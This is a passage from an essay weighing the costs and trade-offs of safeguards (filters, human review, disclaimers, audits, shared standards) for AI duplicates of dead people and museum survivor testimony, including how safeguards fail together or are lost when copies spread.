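A small museum should probably start with human review instead, and add the filter if it can share the cost. With 5,000 conversations and 100 errors, the filter would stop 80 errors at $500 each, while review alone would stop 50 at $50 each.

The price of $0.50 per review in this example is optimistic. At $40 an hour, it pays for 45 seconds of a reviewer's time, which is barely enough to read a conversation and not enough to check it. If a check takes five minutes, review costs about $167,000 a year, or nearly $1,700 for each of the 100 errors it stops. To stop an error, the reviewer also has to check the answer before the visitor hears it, which pauses the conversation.

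The museum could save money by having software pick out doubtful conversations for a person to check. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) examines when an AI moderation system should pass a case to a human, based on the cost of a review relative to the cost of a mistake. In its baseline case, a review costs 64% as much as a mistake. Misquoting a survivor surely does far more harm relative to the price of a review, so a museum should send cases to a person much more readily. Suppose the software picks out 5,000 conversations that contain 160 of the 200 errors left by the filter. At the original $0.50 per review, a reviewer who catches half of those errors stops 80 for $2,500, or about $31 each. The 40 errors that the software misses reach visitors unreviewed.

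The filter will also block some good answers. If it wrongly interrupts 3% of the 49,000 conversations that contain no serious error, 1,470 visitors will miss an answer they should have heard. These missed answers, which the museum's accounts don't record, will be nearly twice as many as the errors the filter stops.

### When safeguards fail together

The estimate of 100 remaining errors depends on the reviewer catching half of what the filter misses. If the reviewer and the filter both work from the same list of known mistakes, the 500 errors the reviewer catches could all be among the 800 that the filter stops anyway. The museum would then have spent $25,000 on review without preventing any more errors, and 200 would remain. If the reviewer instead caught everything the filter missed, none would remain. So a filter that catches 80% of the original 1,000 errors and a reviewer who catches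 50% could leave anywhere from 0 to 200.

There is some evidence that AI checks fail together. Levi and colleagues tested six models from three companies. All six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as content about drugs, alcohol or tobacco, and failed to recognise a story told by someone in a furry costume as content for children. A second model would not have caught either error, but the human reviewers got both right. People made different mistakes. One reviewer misjudged a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, which every model classified correctly, and a senior colleague corrected the error. Those models are now old and their successors are more accurate, but models that learn from similar data can still make the same mistakes. Pairing a filter with a person therefore works better than pairing two filters, provided the person doesn't see the filter's result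 first and simply agree with it.

A museum can use the formula without assuming that the filter and the reviewer fail independently. It can collect errors that got past the filter, mix them with good answers and measure what share of the errors the reviewer catches. If it uses that share as the reviewer's effectiveness, the formula gives the right result even when both tend to miss the same errors.

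The formula can also underestimate how well layers work, because some safeguards work only in combination. Cutting one to save money can therefore make another useless. In the earlier experiment with a misleading AI-generated article, a warning had no effect by itself but made a later correction fully effective. A complaint form is of little use unless the company also preserves the disputed material.

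### When protecting one group hurts another

A disclaimer on every invented sentence protects a dead woman from false quotations and her relatives from false family stories. It can also spoil the comfort for her daughter, who uses the deadbot to feel that her mother is there. In the Colorado study, one man couldn't get back into the conversation after a single wrong greeting, and frequent disclaimers might have the same effect. But disclaimers also protect the daughter's own memories. A service could show invented sentences in a different colour and save the explanation for a transcript she can read later. This would protect her memories less well than a spoken disclaimer, but she might keep the colours switched on. Disclaimers are less of a problem in museums, because visitors don't usually come to be consoled.

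Deletion protects a person who never wanted a duplicate but hurts users who have become attached to it. A partial restriction can also distress users, as Replika's filter on erotic messages did in 2023. If the filter had been there from the first conversation, users would have had nothing to lose. Developers should therefore start with strict limits and relax them if they prove unnecessary. Where a restriction has to come later, Shi and DiFranzo's list of ways to leave includes some gentler options. A user could silence the voice, stop scheduled messages or archive the duplicate, and still keep the original recordings.

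Checking who has authority over a duplicate can intrude on a family's privacy. To verify that a man may duplicate his late wife, a company might ask for his passport, her death certificate and proof of their marriage. It would then hold documents that thieves would want. An age limit raises the same problem on a larger scale, because adults would have to identify themselves so the service could exclude children. Shi and DiFranzo want each duplicate to carry a record of who authorised it, but they say this need not expose private family information to the public. The record could show only that a relative made the duplicate from uploaded messages, or that the person represented recorded the interviews. The company could delete the documents after checking them, though it would then have less evidence if a relative challenged its decision.

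Auditing creates a similar conflict, because finding errors can mean reading private conversations. Reading the logs is reasonable in a museum, where strangers ask about history. But a widower's conversations with a deadbot of his wife may be the most private thing he writes, and an auditor who reads them harms him by invading his privacy. A service could instead test the deadbot with invented questions and read real conversations only with permission or after a complaint, though it would miss some errors that arise only in long, intimate conversations.

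Protecting pupils from graphic testimony can mean breaking a promise to survivors. The foundation says that it promised survivors and their families to preserve their voices intact, and that it takes care not to edit, alter, manipulate or censor any response. Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest that AI could reduce the graphic detail for young children, but acknowledge the concern about altering testimony. A teacher can avoid most of this conflict by choosing which whole answers a class will hear. Leaving out an answer about the gas chambers is an ordinary teaching decision, but having the survivor's duplicate describe them more gently would attribute to her an account she never gave. Selecting whole answers is cheaper as well as more respectful, because each softened version would need its own audit.

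### Copies that escape the safeguards

Most safeguards run on the company's own system. The filter checks the model's output before it reaches the screen, the session limit applies to an account, and complaints go to the company's staff. If someone copies the duplicate and runs it elsewhere, none of these safeguards apply to the copy. This is the most extreme case of safeguards failing together, and adding more layers to the original platform does not prevent it.

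In the invented museum, 100 serious errors a year get past the filter and the reviewer. Suppose someone copies the duplicate to another website, where it has 20,000 conversations a year without safeguards. At the original error rate of 2%, the copy would make 400 serious errors a year, bringing the total to 500. A third check that halved the museum's remaining errors would reduce that total only to 450, because it would not cover the copy.

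People can copy three things from a duplicate. The easiest is a clip of what it says, which a visitor can record with just a phone. A clip can't make new statements, but it may lose the label and source links that appeared around it on the original screen. People can also take the letters, recordings or messages behind the duplicate and build another one with different software. Or they can steal or leak the model and its instructions, which reproduces the whole duplicate. Good security makes theft harder but can't stop someone from using material that is already public.

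Contracts have the same limit. The USC Shoah Foundation has formal agreements with the museums that show its interviews, and it monitors the exhibitions. It can use those agreements to act against a museum that misuses an interview, but not against a visitor who posts a clip, because the visitor never signed one.

Safeguards that stay with a copy when it is shared elsewhere, such as a narrator's separate voice or a restriction to recorded answers, are therefore more useful than their effectiveness on the original platform suggests. A law that covers whoever publishes a copy also applies more widely than a company's terms of service. For clips that are already public, Shi and DiFranzo suggest controls on re-uploading. A platform can recognise an identical file automatically, but small edits make this harder, and the platform would have to search for each new version.

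### Can shared standards make safeguards cheaper?

Some of these costs should fall as developers agree on good practice and share the work. If ten small museums, each with 5,000 conversations a year, share one $40,000 filter, each pays $4,000 and its cost per conversation falls from $14.50 to $7.30. If they also share $20,000 of legal work on consent, each pays $2,000 for it. Each museum still spends $10,000 on its own discussions with the survivor and her family, but its cost per conversation falls to $3.70, with no loss of protection for survivors or visitors.

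Dimensions in Testimony already works partly like this. According to Religion News Service, about 350 of its roughly 1,000 questions were the same for every survivor, and the rest were about that person's own life. Sharing has limits, though, because the team still had to prepare about 650 questions for each survivor.

AI can also reduce costs. Hakimi and colleagues spent $416 on having people label 5,000 comments, and $28 on having GPT-5.2 label nearly 26,000. They still needed people to label a test set to check the model's accuracy, and neither figure includes the cost of designing the task. Machines will probably make filters and routine audits cheap. They will do less to reduce the cost of talking to a survivor about her wishes or settling a dispute between two siblings, so safeguards that protect represented people and relatives will make up a growing share of the total cost. Those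 are also the safeguards that a company can most easily cut without its customers noticing.

If ten museums share a filter, however, an error it misses will appear in all ten, and a visitor who hears it twice may take the second museum as confirmation of the first. The museums should share the filter but have different historians test it. Kozlovski and Makhortykh point out that nobody can develop good practice without prototypes and real cases to learn from. The first museums will therefore have to pay more than those that follow.

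### Do costly safeguards drive people to general chatbots?

A more serious objection is that expensive safeguards may protect people on one service but drive others to a worse one. If a deadbot company had the same costs as the invented museum and passed them on, someone who talked to a deadbot every day would pay $57 a month for safeguards alone. Bianca, who couldn't afford fifty euros, could instead paste her grandmother's messages into a general chatbot, which would have no complaint route for families and might not detect that it was imitating a dead person.

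This is plausible, but nobody has shown how often it happens. In Li and Lan's interviews, 20 of the 26 participants used a general chatbot, which is consistent with it, but Li and Lan don't report whether price affected anyone's choice. People may prefer an app they already have, in which case they would use it even if dedicated services were free and had no safeguards.

Even where displacement happens, it has to be large to cancel the benefit of a good safeguard. In another invented example, a dedicated service seriously harms 10 of every 1,000 users, and a general chatbot harms 12. New safeguards reduce the service's rate to 4. If the higher price drives a quarter of its users to the chatbot, the average for the whole group is 6 per 1,000, still well below 10. More than three quarters would have to leave before the safeguards did more harm than good. But if the safeguards reduced the service's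 rate only to 9, it would take just over a third. The objection is therefore strongest against measures that add a lot to the price and prevent little harm.

This calculation covers only bereaved users, and the effects on their relatives may differ. If a man moves his mother's deadbot to a general chatbot, he may suffer no harm, but his sister loses her only way to complain. A service should consider who would bear the risk if a customer left. It should charge customers little for safeguards that protect other people, or include the cost in the general price.

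The best response is to put inexpensive safeguards on general chatbots too. If they all had a decent crisis response and refused to imitate a dead parent for a child, a mourner who left a dedicated service would lose less protection. Developers of general chatbots can spread the fixed cost of these safeguards over millions of users, so they would spend far less per conversation than a small deadbot company.

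High costs can also push institutions towards something safer. The Tucson museum recorded ten survivors and two survivors' children in 3D, telling short stories, instead of commissioning interactive interviews. Visitors open the recordings by scanning codes beside the exhibits, and a local doctor paid for the project. Bryan Carter, whose university centre made the recordings, said the museum wanted something more natural than answers to scripted questions, so price may not have been the reason for the choice. The format removes the risk of wrong answers, though visitors can't ask questions.
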